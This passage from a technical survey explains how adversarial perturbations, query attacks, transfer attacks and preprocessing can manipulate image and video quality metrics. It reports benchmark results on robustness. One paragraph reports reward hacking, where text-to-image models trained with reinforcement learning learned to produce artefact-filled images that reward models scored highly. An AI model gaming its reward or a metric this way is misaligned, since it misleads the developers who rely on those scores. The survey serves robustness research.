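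In 2023 Ghildyal and Liu used stAdv to attack an AlexNet-based variant of LPIPS. The attack reversed 4,658 of the variant's 11,303 correct judgements (41%). For further tests, they removed the images with larger pixel changes and any whose alteration they could see, which left 2,726, or 24% of the correct judgements.

### Attacking the order of a whole set

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Score Changes*, designed an attack that targets the images' ranking as well as their scores, because SROCC barely changes when every score rises by a similar amount. Optimising all the images together would take too much memory, so they split the problem into two stages.

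The first stage works only with numbers. Given the metric's original scores *s*, it looks for a set of target scores *s*\* that minimises

$$\text{SROCC}(s^*,s)-\lambda_1\text{Var}(s^*)-\lambda_2\text{MSE}(s^*,s)$$

A low SROCC means the order is reversed, and a high MSE (here the average squared difference between the new and old scores) means the scores changed a lot. Ranks are hard to optimise because a small change in a score doesn't affect its rank unless the score passes a neighbouring one, so the researchers used a smooth approximation of the ranks.

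The variance term, Var, keeps the target scores apart. Yang and colleagues show why this is needed with three images that score 3, 2 and 1. Targets of 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01 would reverse their order. But if the attack reaches 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98 instead, the original order remains, even though every score is within 0.03 of its target.

In the second stage, the attacker alters each image separately, using ten signed gradient steps to bring the image's score as close as possible to its target. Each pixel can change by at most 0.005, or about 1.3/255.

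Yang and colleagues tested the attack in 2024 on 232 photographs from LIVE in the Wild and compared it with four others, including Zhang and colleagues' attack and two kinds of universal perturbation. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with human scores. The comparison attack for each metric is whichever of the four lowered that correlation most.

| Metric | No attack | Best comparison attack | Two-stage attack | Average score change, two-stage attack |
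|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBCNN | 0.868 | −0.061 | −0.716 | 67.5 |
| HyperIQA | 0.879 | 0.332 | −0.494 | 58.3 |
| MANIQA | 0.827 | 0.141 | −0.439 | 29.8 |
| LIQE | 0.874 | 0.195 | −0.526 | 75.0 |

The benefit of choosing targets is clearest on MANIQA. The two-stage attack and Zhang and colleagues' attack both changed its scores by an average of 29.8 points, but Zhang and colleagues' attack left the correlation at 0.141. The two-stage attack did better there because it chose which scores to raise and which to lower. Across the four metrics, it moved images by an average of 106 to 112 places in the ranking. The largest possible average for 232 images is 116, which occurs when the top and bottom halves swap places.

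Yang and colleagues computed the perturbations for two of the four comparison attacks on a different model and then transferred them, which put those two attacks at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues' attack was not one of the two, so this does not affect the comparison on MANIQA.

The attacker must also be able to alter every image in the set. A website owner who wants better placement in image search controls only a few of the images, and an entrant in a benchmark controls only their own results, so both would raise their own scores instead. Shumitskaya and colleagues add that an attack that raises scores may go unnoticed if it leaves the correlation with human ratings unchanged. A reversed ranking would show up in the first comparison with those ratings. The ranking attack is therefore more useful for testing how badly a metric can fail than for cheating.

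### Reversing a comparison with a reference

Ghildyal and Liu's 2023 attacks on full-reference metrics aimed to reverse a judgement of which of two distorted images is closer to the reference. If *s*₁ is the metric's distance from the reference to the closer image and *s*₂ its distance to the other one, their attack raises *s*₁ until it exceeds *s*₂. It does this by increasing

$$J=\left(\frac{s_2}{s_1+s_2}-1\right)^2$$

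The fraction is close to 1 when the metric clearly separates the two images, and the judgement flips when the fraction falls below 0.5. The table gives the share of correct judgements that each attack reversed under the limits described earlier (about 6.4/255 for a single step and 3.8/255 for up to 30 small steps).

| Metric | Correct judgements before the attack | Reversed by one step | Reversed by small steps |
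|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 9,750 | 39% | 24% |
| SSIM | 9,883 | 70% | 54% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 10,191 | 87% | almost 100% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 11,303 | 64% | 78% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 10,976 | 77% | 88% |
| DISTS | 11,158 | 27% | 21% |

DISTS, a learned metric that compares structure and texture, resisted attack about as well as plain Euclidean distance and agreed with people far more often. WaDIQaM-FR, another learned metric, failed almost every time. The small-step perturbations used against it had a root-mean-square size of only 0.7 on the 0–255 scale. Ghildyal and Liu's published procedure doesn't round pixel values to whole numbers, as saving an ordinary image file does, so saving would erase some of those changes and could lower the attack's success rate.

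The judgements that the metric had got wrong were kept in a separate group. These were much easier to reverse because the two distances were closer to begin with (an average gap of 0.024, against 0.169 for the correct judgements). For the AlexNet version of LPIPS, an attack with small steps reversed 99% of them. Reversing a wrong judgement also makes the metric agree with people, so including these cases would have mixed successful attacks with accidental corrections.

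The images in these tests measured only 64 × 64 pixels, but SSIM, at least, is also vulnerable on larger images. On a second dataset, Ghildyal and Liu attacked the images at two sizes, and small steps reversed 43% of SSIM's correct judgements at 64 × 64 and 37% at 256 × 256.

### Training a network to raise the score

An attacker can also use a metric's gradients to train a network that processes images. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained a small network to alter images before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would get a better score. The network had 32,707 weights, compared with about 60 million in KonCept, and they trained a separate version for each metric on 11,000 images.

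They then showed 531 people pairs of compressed images, one with this preprocessing and one without. LPIPS gave the preprocessed version the better score in 90.0% of cases, but people chose it in only 32.2%. For DISTS the figures were 73.8% and 22.4%. The gap was largest for VIF, at 76.3% against 1.3%. VIF is a hand-written formula, so the problem is not limited to learned metrics. The researchers used only a few image pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but people disagreed with every metric tested. PSNR and SSIM revealed the manipulation best, because their scores generally got worse when the target metric's score improved.

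The same thing can happen to developers who only want better pictures, because a metric that matches people's ratings of existing photographs may score the new images produced by training wrongly. Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest case in 2022 by removing the term that keeps the image close to the original and maximising each of their four metrics alone. All four gave higher scores to images with annoying distortions. Antsiferova and colleagues mention a milder example from 2019, in which optimising LPIPS made images brighter.

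In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested eleven full-reference metrics by using them as training objectives for networks that remove noise, remove blur, enlarge images or compress them. People then judged the resulting images, and the researchers used those judgements to rank the metrics. They chose this test because developers had tuned metrics on the same few rating datasets for years, so a high correlation on those datasets may partly reflect overfitting. Antsiferova and colleagues cite a warning from later work by Ding and others that using an unstable metric as a training objective can lead to incorrect restorations.

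No-reference metrics are attractive as training objectives because they don't need a perfect original. In *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?*, Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024) trained several video-enlarging networks to optimise such metrics directly. Straightforward training produced artefacts, which a special training procedure could reduce. The metrics can therefore still serve as objectives, but a good correlation with human ratings isn't enough to make them safe.

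Developers often refine text-to-image models by reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the generated images and training makes high-scoring kinds of image more likely. Many reward models closely resemble no-reference metrics, since they predict how attractive people will find an image. Others check whether the image matches the prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined both kinds and found that training with different reward models led to images that scored highly despite being full of artefacts. Reinforcement learning generally needs only the scores, so a generator can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes without access to its gradients.

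Combining several rewards only partly reduced the problem, presumably because some artefacts raise more than one score. The researchers then trained a small model, ArtifactReward, on selected examples to penalise artefacts. Adding it to the training made the images noticeably more realistic. But ArtifactReward is also a learned score, and longer training against it could expose its mistakes.

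## What can an attacker do without knowing the model?

An attacker who can't compute a metric's gradients can still learn from its scores or attack a substitute. Sometimes ordinary sharpening or extra contrast is enough to raise the score.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct way to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value slightly, query the metric for the new score, and repeat this for every value. For an image of KonCept's input size, each step of the attack takes 589,824 queries.

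Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the values at once. The attacker draws a random noise pattern *u*, then submits one copy of the image with a little of the pattern added and one with the same amount subtracted. If the two copies score 50.3 and 49.9, the score rises in the direction of *u*, so the attacker should move the image that way. Averaging over *n* patterns, each weighted by its difference in score, gives an estimate of the gradient:

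$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)\big)\,u_i$$

Here σ sets the strength of the noise. The estimate is rough because a few thousand patterns cover only a small part of a space with 589,824 dimensions. If the score changes almost linearly near the image, 10,000 queries (5,000 patterns) give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.09. For a change of the same Euclidean size, following this estimate moves the score about 9% as far as the true gradient would, but about 70 times as far as a typical random direction would.

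The Square attack uses random search and doesn't estimate a gradient. The attacker picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel inside it up or down by the maximum allowed amount, and queries the metric for the new score. The attacker keeps the change if the score moves in the intended direction, discards it if not, and then tries another square. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on.

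Plain noise is much less useful. *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) tested Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, for pixel values from 0 to 1. The noise misled an image classifier in 92.6% of 500 trials but changed HyperIQA's score by an average of only 2.09 points out of 100. The researchers concluded that an attack on a quality metric needs a more carefully chosen direction. But noise that strong gives a PSNR of only about 16 dB and would be easily visible, so the small change in score also suggests that HyperIQA failed to detect real damage.

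### Random search in two directions

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) adapts random search to quality metrics by choosing a direction for each image. If the original scores above the middle of the scale, the attack lowers the score, and otherwise it raises it. The attacker minimises

$$L=\begin{cases}f(x') & \text{if } f(x)>\text{midpoint}\\ -f(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

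An attack that only maximises the squared change in score can raise or lower the score. On a scale from 0 to 10, it might push an image that scores 8 up towards 10, a gain of at most two points, when pushing it down could lower the score by up to eight. The split uses the metric's own score, so the attacker doesn't need human ratings.

The attack starts by changing every pixel value by +3/255 or −3/255 at random. At each step, it replaces the perturbation in a few random squares and keeps the result if *L* falls. Against three of the four metrics tested, the attack used two squares per step, each initially covering 4% of the image. In a 512 × 384 pixel image, the sides of the squares shrink from about 89 pixels to about 4 during the search.

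The researchers allowed 10,000 queries per image and attacked 50 images from each of three datasets. The table shows the rank correlation with human scores before and after the attack.

| Metric | LIVE | CSIQ | TID2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBCNN | 0.96 → 0.32 | 0.89 → −0.07 | 0.86 → 0.33 |
| UNIQUE | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.77 → −0.31 | 0.80 → −0.41 |
| TReS | 0.97 → 0.14 | 0.91 → −0.28 | 0.93 → −0.23 |
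| LIQE | 0.97 → 0.39 | 0.87 → 0.26 | 0.80 → 0.21 |

On average, the scores moved by 18% to 49% of the largest change possible for each image. Smaller budgets also lowered the correlation for TReS on CSIQ, from 0.91 to 0.60 at 1/255, to 0.08 at 2/255 and to −0.28 at 3/255. These figures understate the worst case, since UNIQUE's scores were still moving when the queries ran out.

Choosing a direction mostly affects the ranking. With squared error as the objective against TReS on CSIQ, the scores moved almost as far as with the two-directional version (44% of the possible change, against 49%), but the correlation fell only to 0.39. The two-directional version isn't always stronger. Against DBCNN on TID2013, it gave a correlation of 0.33, while squared error gave −0.24.

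### Guiding the search with texture

*Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* describes an attack that makes at most 8,000 queries per image and starts from a pattern likely to work. The pattern consists of the fine texture and scattered noise left after subtracting blurred copies from two high-quality photographs. The attack adds this texture only at edges and in the parts of the image that attract attention. It also limits the change at each pixel using a map of just-noticeable differences (JND), a model's estimate of the largest change people would miss.

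The attack then raises or lowers the score in stages, each with its own score boundary. Once the texture has pushed the score past a boundary, the attack looks for a smaller change that still does so. It takes the texture direction *u* and a random, smoother direction *v* at right angles to it, and moves the image along an arc:

$$x(\theta)=x_{\text{prev}}+d\cos\theta\,(u\cos\theta+v\sin\theta)$$

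Here *x*ₚᵣₑᵥ is the image from the previous stage and *d* is the size of the first change. The change has length *d* cos θ, so it shrinks as θ grows. A binary search over θ finds the smallest change that still passes the boundary. The next boundary is further away, and the attack moves it closer if 200 attempts fail to reach it.

In the 2024 tests, DBCNN's rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.95 to 0.40 on LIVE and from 0.81 to 0.11 on LIVE in the Wild. HyperIQA's fell from 0.98 to 0.83 on LIVE and from 0.85 to 0.41 on LIVE in the Wild. All four metrics tested lost more correlation on LIVE in the Wild, whose photographs have natural flaws instead of artificially added ones.

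One variant raised every score instead of lowering the scores of good images and raising those of bad ones. The average error against human scores was almost the same (20.5 points, against 20.9), but DBCNN's correlation on LIVE stayed at 0.88. As with the random search, choosing a direction for each image affected the ranking far more than it affected the size of the errors.

The JND limit weakens the attack considerably. Without it, the correlation for DBCNN on LIVE fell to −0.30, but SSIM between the attacked image and the original dropped from 0.87 to 0.73. The researchers compared their attack with SimBA, which changes one colour value of one pixel at a time. After 20,000 queries, SimBA had lowered the correlation only to 0.71, but its images had an SSIM of 0.95. Part of the guided attack's advantage may therefore come from making larger changes. The researchers judged the two sets of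 images hard to tell apart by eye, but didn't run a viewing test.

### Attacking video metrics

Video gives an attacker many more values to change, since a single high-definition frame holds about 6.2 million. *Vulnerabilities in Video Quality Assessment Models* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, 2023) makes this manageable by dividing each frame's three colour channels into patches of 56 × 56 values. A high-definition frame has 1,938 such patches, and each query tests about six of them. The attack adds or subtracts a random pattern of +5/255 and −5/255 in the chosen patches and keeps the change if the score moves towards the wrong end of the scale.

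This takes 300 queries per frame, so a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second would need 72,000. Using the same changes for eight frames at a time cuts that to 9,000 but weakens the attack. On the KoNViD-1k dataset, the VSFA metric's correlation with human scores fell from 0.79 to −0.03 when the attack treated every frame separately, and to 0.27 when it grouped eight frames together. Attacking only a tenth of the frames left the correlation at 0.68, while a white-box attack on the same share of frames lowered it to −0.27.

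The attack works less well against metrics that measure how the picture changes from frame to frame. The researchers tested this on two metrics, removing the motion features from BVQA-2022 and adding some to VSFA. The table shows each version's rank correlation with human scores after the attack.

| Metric | Dataset | Without motion features | With motion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVQA-2022 | KoNViD-1k | −0.18 | 0.20 |
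| BVQA-2022 | LSVQ | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| VSFA | KoNViD-1k | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| VSFA | LSVQ | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing individual frames has less effect on information that comes from the differences between frames. The comparison is fairly convincing because it changes one part of each metric and keeps the rest. But motion features give only partial protection. The complete version of BVQA-2022 had a correlation of 0.84 on KoNViD-1k before the attack. The attack also didn't target motion, and one that deliberately changed the differences between frames might do better.

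### Attacking a substitute

Thousands of queries take time, and a website could notice or block them. An attacker who computes the perturbation on a substitute metric avoids those queries, but the result has to work on a model it wasn't made for. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* found that perturbations mostly failed to transfer in this way. When the researchers gave images made by querying one metric to the other three, the scores moved by only 2% to 11% of the possible change. On LIVE, the rank correlation with human scores fell by at most 0.04. The researchers call the perturbations not transferable, which is a little too strong, because some correlations on CSIQ fell by more than 0.1. The largest drop there was from 0.86 to 0.72, when LIQE scored images made to fool TReS.

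A substitute model works better if it resembles the target. *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* tested Korhonen and You's attack, which computes its perturbations on a variant of ResNet50, against the SFA metric, which uses a similar network. On LIVE in the Wild, the attack raised SFA's average error from 9.2 to 22.3 points, while the guided query attack raised it to 16.5.

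Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEGA*, designed an attack specifically to transfer. They assumed that metrics trained for the same task have broadly similar gradients, but that each one also has fine, irregular detail of its own. Averaging should remove some of this detail and keep what the metrics share. In September 2025 they published the Signed Ensemble Gaussian Attack (SEGA), which works as follows:

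1. Make ten copies of the image with different random noise (standard deviation 10/255) and compute a substitute metric's gradient on each.
2. Do the same for two more substitutes and average all thirty gradients.
3. Take the sign of each value in the average and change the pixel values by 0.03, or about 7.7/255, in that direction.
4. Cancel the change where the averaged gradient is very small, since it would barely move the score, and where a JND map indicates that people would notice it.

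If *s*ₖ is one of *K* substitutes and *m* is the number of noisy copies for each, the averaged gradient is

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\nabla s_k(x+\sigma u_{k,j})\Big)$$

Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on how far this average can be from the target's gradient:

$$\|\hat g(x)-\nabla h(x)\|\le\left(L\sigma+\frac{C}{\sigma}\right)\mathbb{E}\|u\|$$

Here *h* is the target metric, *L* limits how fast its gradient can change, and *C* is the largest difference between its score and any substitute's score. More noise makes the first term larger and the second smaller, so the best noise level should lie in between. This matches the experiments, where the attack was weaker at 5/255 and 25/255 than at 10/255. But the formula doesn't explain why several substitutes work better than one. *C* depends on the substitute that differs most from the target, so adding another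 can only leave the bound unchanged or loosen it. The bound is also very loose for large images, because the last factor is about 768 at KonCept's input size.

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues attacked each of four metrics, using the other three as substitutes. They measured the rank correlation between the target metric's scores before and after the attack, not with human scores. The table compares SEGA with the earlier attack that changed the ranking most in each case.

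| Target | LIVE in the Wild: SEGA | LIVE in the Wild: best earlier attack | KonIQ-10k: SEGA | KonIQ-10k: best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DBCNN | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| LIQE | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

SEGA moved the scores by an average of 5 to 22 points out of 100. The 5-point result was on LinearityIQA with KonIQ-10k, where SEGA did clearly worse than an earlier universal perturbation. The comparison favoured the universal perturbation, because the researchers optimised it on the test images and reported its result for the best of the three substitutes. An attacker who can't see the target's scores wouldn't know which substitute to choose.

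SEGA also needs some information from the target model, because it uses the target's score for an image to decide whether to raise or lower that score. This takes one query per image instead of thousands. An attacker who only wants a higher score could skip the query.

These results don't contradict the weak transfer found in 2024, because SEGA's budget is about two and a half times as large and the random search kept thousands of small changes only because they worked on one particular metric. An ablation on DBCNN, which removed parts of SEGA in turn, gives some idea of how much the averaging adds at a fixed budget. Adding noise strengthened the attack more than adding substitutes did. With one substitute and no noise, the correlation between scores before and after the attack was 0.84. Using three substitutes lowered it to 0.79, adding noise to a single substitute lowered it to 0.67, and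 doing both lowered it to 0.57.

Liu and colleagues compared SEGA with both query attacks on DBCNN. SEGA took 1.3 seconds per image, while the query attacks took almost 30. The random search moved the scores by 41 points on average, against 10 for SEGA, but SEGA changed the images' ranking more. The guided attack did worst, moving the scores by 6 points, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the originals.

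That last result is hard to reconcile with the guided attack's first publication, in which DBCNN's correlation with human scores on the same dataset fell from 0.81 to 0.11. If DBCNN's scores after the attack have a correlation of 0.84 with its scores before it, and the earlier scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores, the later scores' correlation with human scores can't be lower than about 0.37. The attack must have been much weaker in the second test, perhaps because of different settings. Two 2024 reruns of the 2023 video attack on single images also disagree, with DBCNN's correlation on LIVE after the attack at 0.52 in one and 0.87 in the other. Researchers who test a competitor's attack may not find its best settings, so the original results are probably a better guide to what each attack can do.

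### Raising VMAF with ordinary processing

VMAF is a full-reference video metric that Netflix developed with the University of Southern California. It combines several older measures, including VIF, using a regression model trained on human ratings. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) tried to raise its score with ordinary video-editing operations. They tried gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the middle tones, and unsharp masking, which sharpens a frame by adding back the difference between it and a blurred copy. They also tried CLAHE, which increases contrast separately in each small region, up to a set limit.

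They used a genetic algorithm to find the best settings for each method, repeatedly varying the settings that had given the highest VMAF score. This is also a query attack, but it searches over a few settings instead of millions of pixel values. They also optimised a small filter by changing its weights one at a time and recomputing VMAF, a method that would be far too slow for every pixel in a video.

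On 618 high-definition videos, CLAHE raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. Histogram equalisation, a simpler way to increase contrast that has no settings to tune, raised the score by at least 37.9% for a quarter of the videos. An unaltered video scores about 100 when compared with itself, so a rise of 218.8% takes the score past 300, and a tool that caps scores at 100 would hide such gains on undamaged video. The gains matter more after compression, which lowers the score and leaves room for it to rise. When the researchers compressed the processed videos at 2 to 10 megabits per second, the gains stayed about the same and were generally larger at the higher rates.

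In a test with 114 people and six videos, viewers chose between pairs of versions. The researchers report that people preferred the original in 58.3% of direct comparisons, although processing had raised VMAF by an average of 46%. This shows only a weak preference for the original. The researchers concluded that the versions were mostly indistinguishable, but people can easily see that one video has more contrast than another and still like both. The combination of gamma correction and unsharp masking looked worst. One tone-mapping method, which redistributes brightness values, ranked above the original, so some of the increase in VMAF accompanied pictures that people liked.

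Netflix had already introduced VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which aims to exclude the benefit of such processing. It recommends NEG for comparing codecs and ordinary VMAF for judging compression and enhancement together. Siniukov and colleagues found that gamma correction with unsharp masking still raised NEG by an average of 5.9% and a maximum of 23.6%, with gains above 5% in 15 of 22 videos. NEG is still much harder to manipulate than ordinary VMAF. These figures apply to the models available in 2021, and a later version would need its own test.

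Codec developers have built this kind of processing into their software. The VMAF option in libaom, an encoder for the AV1 video format, processes each frame before compression. According to Siniukov and colleagues, libaom's developers reported in 2020 that they could reach the same VMAF score with 37.91% less data by preprocessing the video, and with 4.69% less by changing only how the encoder balances file size against quality.

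As an invented example, suppose a video scores 90 on VMAF at 10 megabits per second. Preprocessing raises the score, so the encoder can compress the video harder until the score falls back to 90, at about 6.2 megabits per second. Judged by VMAF, the codec appears to need 38% less data, although viewers may not find the two versions equally good. Siniukov and colleagues noted in their 2022 work on preprocessing for JPEG that the option's repeated search slows compression dramatically. Their own small network needs only one pass per image.

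## Which metrics are easiest to manipulate?

Which metrics are easiest to manipulate depends on the attack. A metric can barely react to a universal perturbation (one fixed pattern added to every image) and still fail badly when an attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. This happened in the benchmark that Antsiferova and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, which ran nine attacks on fifteen no-reference metrics.

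### Fifteen metrics under nine attacks

Thirteen of the metrics score images, and two (VSFA and MDTVSFA) score video. All nine attacks tried to raise the score, since people who cheat usually want a higher one. Three attacks used universal perturbations, and four belonged to the FGSM family, which follows the sign of the gradient. The other two were Korhonen and You's texture attack and an attack that holds MSE fixed. The researchers trained the universal perturbations on three image collections and tested every attack on three other collections, which included 1,000 small images and 24 high-definition videos.

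To compare metrics with different scales, they rescaled the scores so that unattacked images ran from 0 to 1, then mapped all the metrics to a common distribution. Their main measure, the robustness score, is

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_{10}\frac{\max\{1-f(x'_i),\,f(x_i)\}}{|f(x'_i)-f(x_i)|}$$

The fraction divides the largest change the measure allows for by the actual change. An image whose score rises from 0.70 to 0.77 gets a value of 1, because the score moved a tenth of the allowed distance. A value of 0 means the score moved the whole distance.

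The table below also gives the average gain and, for two of the attacks, the energy distance. The energy distance compares the distribution of scores before and after an attack, and is negative if the attack lowered the average score. Lower is better in every column except the robustness score.

| Metric | Average gain | Robustness score | Energy distance, optimised universal pattern | Energy distance, I-FGSM |
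|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 0.986 | −0.390 | 1.403 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.152 | −0.024 | 1.203 |
| RankIQA | 0.184 | 0.843 | 0.295 | 1.063 |
| HyperIQA | 0.232 | 0.740 | 0.072 | 1.366 |
| MetaIQA | 0.241 | 1.168 | 0.183 | 1.307 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.702 | 0.632 | 0.836 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.279 | 0.990 | 0.756 | 1.011 |
| KonCept | 0.328 | 0.584 | 0.419 | 1.248 |
| WSP | 0.380 | 0.893 | 0.784 | 1.260 |
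| TReS | 0.433 | 0.320 | 0.691 | 1.223 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.521 | 0.449 | 0.943 | 1.190 |
| SPAQ | 0.671 | 0.493 | 0.605 | 1.514 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.683 | 0.267 | 1.022 | 1.284 |
| VSFA | 0.899 | 0.659 | 1.151 | 2.054 |
| FPR | 2.591 | −0.229 | 1.705 | 3.344 |

FPR is clearly the easiest to manipulate. On average, the attacks raised its scores by more than two and a half times the range of its scores on unattacked images. FPR has no reference image, so it predicts the features of an undistorted original. An attacker who changes the image can also change that prediction, which may partly explain why FPR is so easy to manipulate, though the benchmark didn't test this.

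No metric is clearly the hardest to manipulate. MANIQA has the lowest average gain, partly because two of the three universal perturbations noticeably lowered its scores, offsetting some of the gains from other attacks. Under I-FGSM, the many-step version of FGSM, it ranks only twelfth of the fifteen metrics. MetaIQA has the best robustness score but ranks only tenth under I-FGSM. The logarithm in the robustness formula raises the score a lot when an attack hardly works. For example, a metric that one attack moves by 0.5% of the allowed distance and another moves by 50% scores 1.3, better than the 1.0 of a metric that both attacks move by 10%.

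Antsiferova and colleagues concluded that MANIQA, MetaIQA, NIMA, RankIQA and MDTVSFA are safer to use than the rest. That is reasonable if attackers use a mixture of attacks like theirs. But someone with a copy of the metric would choose the strongest attack, so the I-FGSM column is a better guide to that case. CLIP-IQA does best against I-FGSM, but an energy distance of *E* means that scores moved by at least *E*²/2 on average, so even CLIP-IQA's scores moved by about a third of their normal range. MANIQA's moved by nearly the whole range.

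The researchers noticed that robust metrics often crop or resize the image before scoring it. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which could remove some of a fine perturbation. MetaIQA does neither, and they attributed its resistance to its fairly small network and its training on many kinds of distortion. These explanations come from comparing existing metrics that differ in many ways. A direct test of resizing would attack the same metric with and without that step.

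The Lomonosov Moscow State University group that runs the benchmark (MSU, 2023) added 23 metrics in September 2024, including full-reference ones, bringing the total to more than 40. The main table on its online leaderboard averages results over all the attacks, so it can hide the same differences as the 2024 averages. Separate tables cover universal and iterative attacks, and the iterative table is more useful to anyone worried about an attacker who has the model.

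### Are full-reference metrics harder to attack?

In 2024, Antsiferova and colleagues tested only no-reference metrics, partly because they said these were more vulnerable than metrics that use a reference image. Their results can't support that claim, since they tested no full-reference metrics for comparison. They measured how much the attacks damaged the images with PSNR, SSIM and MSE, which they described as more stable. But all three compare an image with a reference and involve no learning, and either property could explain the stability.

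Two older studies in the survey did test both kinds of metric. Ciaramello and Reibman used nine metrics and 473 images in 2011, and Liu and Reibman used eleven metrics and 60 images in 2016. Both looked for ordinary failures, such as a score that doesn't rise steadily as a distortion gets stronger, so they provide little evidence about computed perturbations.

Ghildyal and Liu's 2023 experiments, the main evidence on full-reference metrics, measured how often an attack reversed a comparison between two images. The 2024 benchmark measured how much an attack raised the score of a single image, and it used different images and attack settings, including different budgets. The reversal rate of 78% for LPIPS and the gain of 0.328 for KonCept therefore don't show which metric is easier to manipulate.

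Full-reference metrics vary too much in robustness for a general statement about them to be reliable. According to Antsiferova and colleagues, the 2023 results showed that more accurate, learned metrics are less robust than traditional ones. This fits LPIPS but not DISTS, which was both more accurate and harder to attack than SSIM.

*R-LPIPS* (2023) instead attacked LPIPS by increasing the measured distance between an image and a slightly altered copy. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.05, or about 12.8/255. This limit guarantees a PSNR of only 26 dB, so some changes may have been visible, and the result is hard to compare with attacks limited to 2/255 or 4/255.

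Even with matched budgets, the comparison could be unfair, because an attacker can also move a distorted image back towards its reference. If compression has moved every pixel value by 4 out of 255, an attacker with a budget of 2/255 can move each value halfway back, which raises PSNR by 6 dB. A rise in a full-reference score can therefore partly reflect a real improvement in the image, and a fair comparison would need people to judge the attacked images. This argument is convincing for PSNR, which measures only pixel error, but there is no good evidence that it holds for learned full-reference metrics in general.

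### Preferring the worse photograph

A user can't tell from an average gain whether an attack would change a decision. Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma (2026), in *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?*, tested whether it would, using underwater photographs, which lose contrast and red light with depth. Researchers use no-reference metrics to compare programs that restore these photographs, because no clean original exists.

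Singh and colleagues took 50 scenes from each of three datasets in which people had rated several enhanced versions of every photograph. They attacked each scene's raw photograph with ten gradient steps and checked whether it then scored higher than the enhanced version people had rated highest. They saved each attacked photograph as an 8-bit file before scoring it, so the attack had to work even after pixel values were rounded.

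At 2/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 scenes against all five metrics tested: MUSIQ, LIQE, TOPIQ-NR, CLIP-IQA+ and RALI. PSNR never fell below 43.8 dB, so the changes were probably invisible. Before the attack, CLIP-IQA+ already scored the raw photograph higher in 57% of scenes, but LIQE did so in only 9%, so the attack had to reverse LIQE's ranking in many more scenes.

The datasets contain ratings only for the enhanced versions, and people might have preferred the raw photograph to the best enhancement in some scenes. This weakens the assumption that every attacked photograph should have scored lower, but it hardly affects the main finding, because the attack reversed the ranking every time a metric had originally scored the enhancement higher.

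The researchers then scored the photographs attacked at 8/255 with the other metrics. The table shows how often the raw photograph scored better than the best enhancement.

| Metric used to compute the attack | MUSIQ | LIQE | TOPIQ-NR | CLIP-IQA+ | RALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 9% | 45% | 57% | 35% |
| MUSIQ | 100% | 25% | 50% | 56% | 11% |
| LIQE | 54% | 100% | 56% | 39% | 51% |
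| TOPIQ-NR | 32% | 33% | 100% | 82% | 13% |
| CLIP-IQA+ | 13% | 16% | 51% | 100% | 6% |
| RALI | 61% | 45% | 55% | 55% | 100% |

Perturbations computed on RALI raised the rate under MUSIQ from 33% to 61%, well beyond the sampling error of about 4 points for each figure. Perturbations computed on MUSIQ lowered the rate under RALI from 35% to 11%. The rate rose in twelve of the twenty combinations of two different metrics and fell in the other eight. An attack computed on a substitute metric can therefore work on the target metric, but the wrong substitute may worsen the image's score.

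Some of these changes may be a reaction to noise in general. The three attacks that lowered RALI's rate to between 6% and 13% also raised the rate for UIQM, a hand-written formula for underwater images that nobody had attacked, from 17% to 46% or 47%. In a separate test with random noise, UIQM scored the mildly noisy version of a photograph higher 84% of the time, and RALI never did. Singh and colleagues would need a control with random noise of the same strength to show how much of the transfer comes from weaknesses that the metrics share. The published transfer results also use only the 8/255 budget, at which average PSNR was 34 to 36 dB and some changes may have been visible.

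Earlier tests found less transfer. In 2024, Shumitskaya and colleagues tried eight one-step attacks between PaQ-2-PiQ, HyperIQA and TReS, and all transferred poorly. The team suggested that the metrics' designs were too different and that metrics may rely on different regions of an image. The disagreement with the underwater results is not surprising, because the underwater attacks took ten steps and the two transfer tests had no metrics in common.

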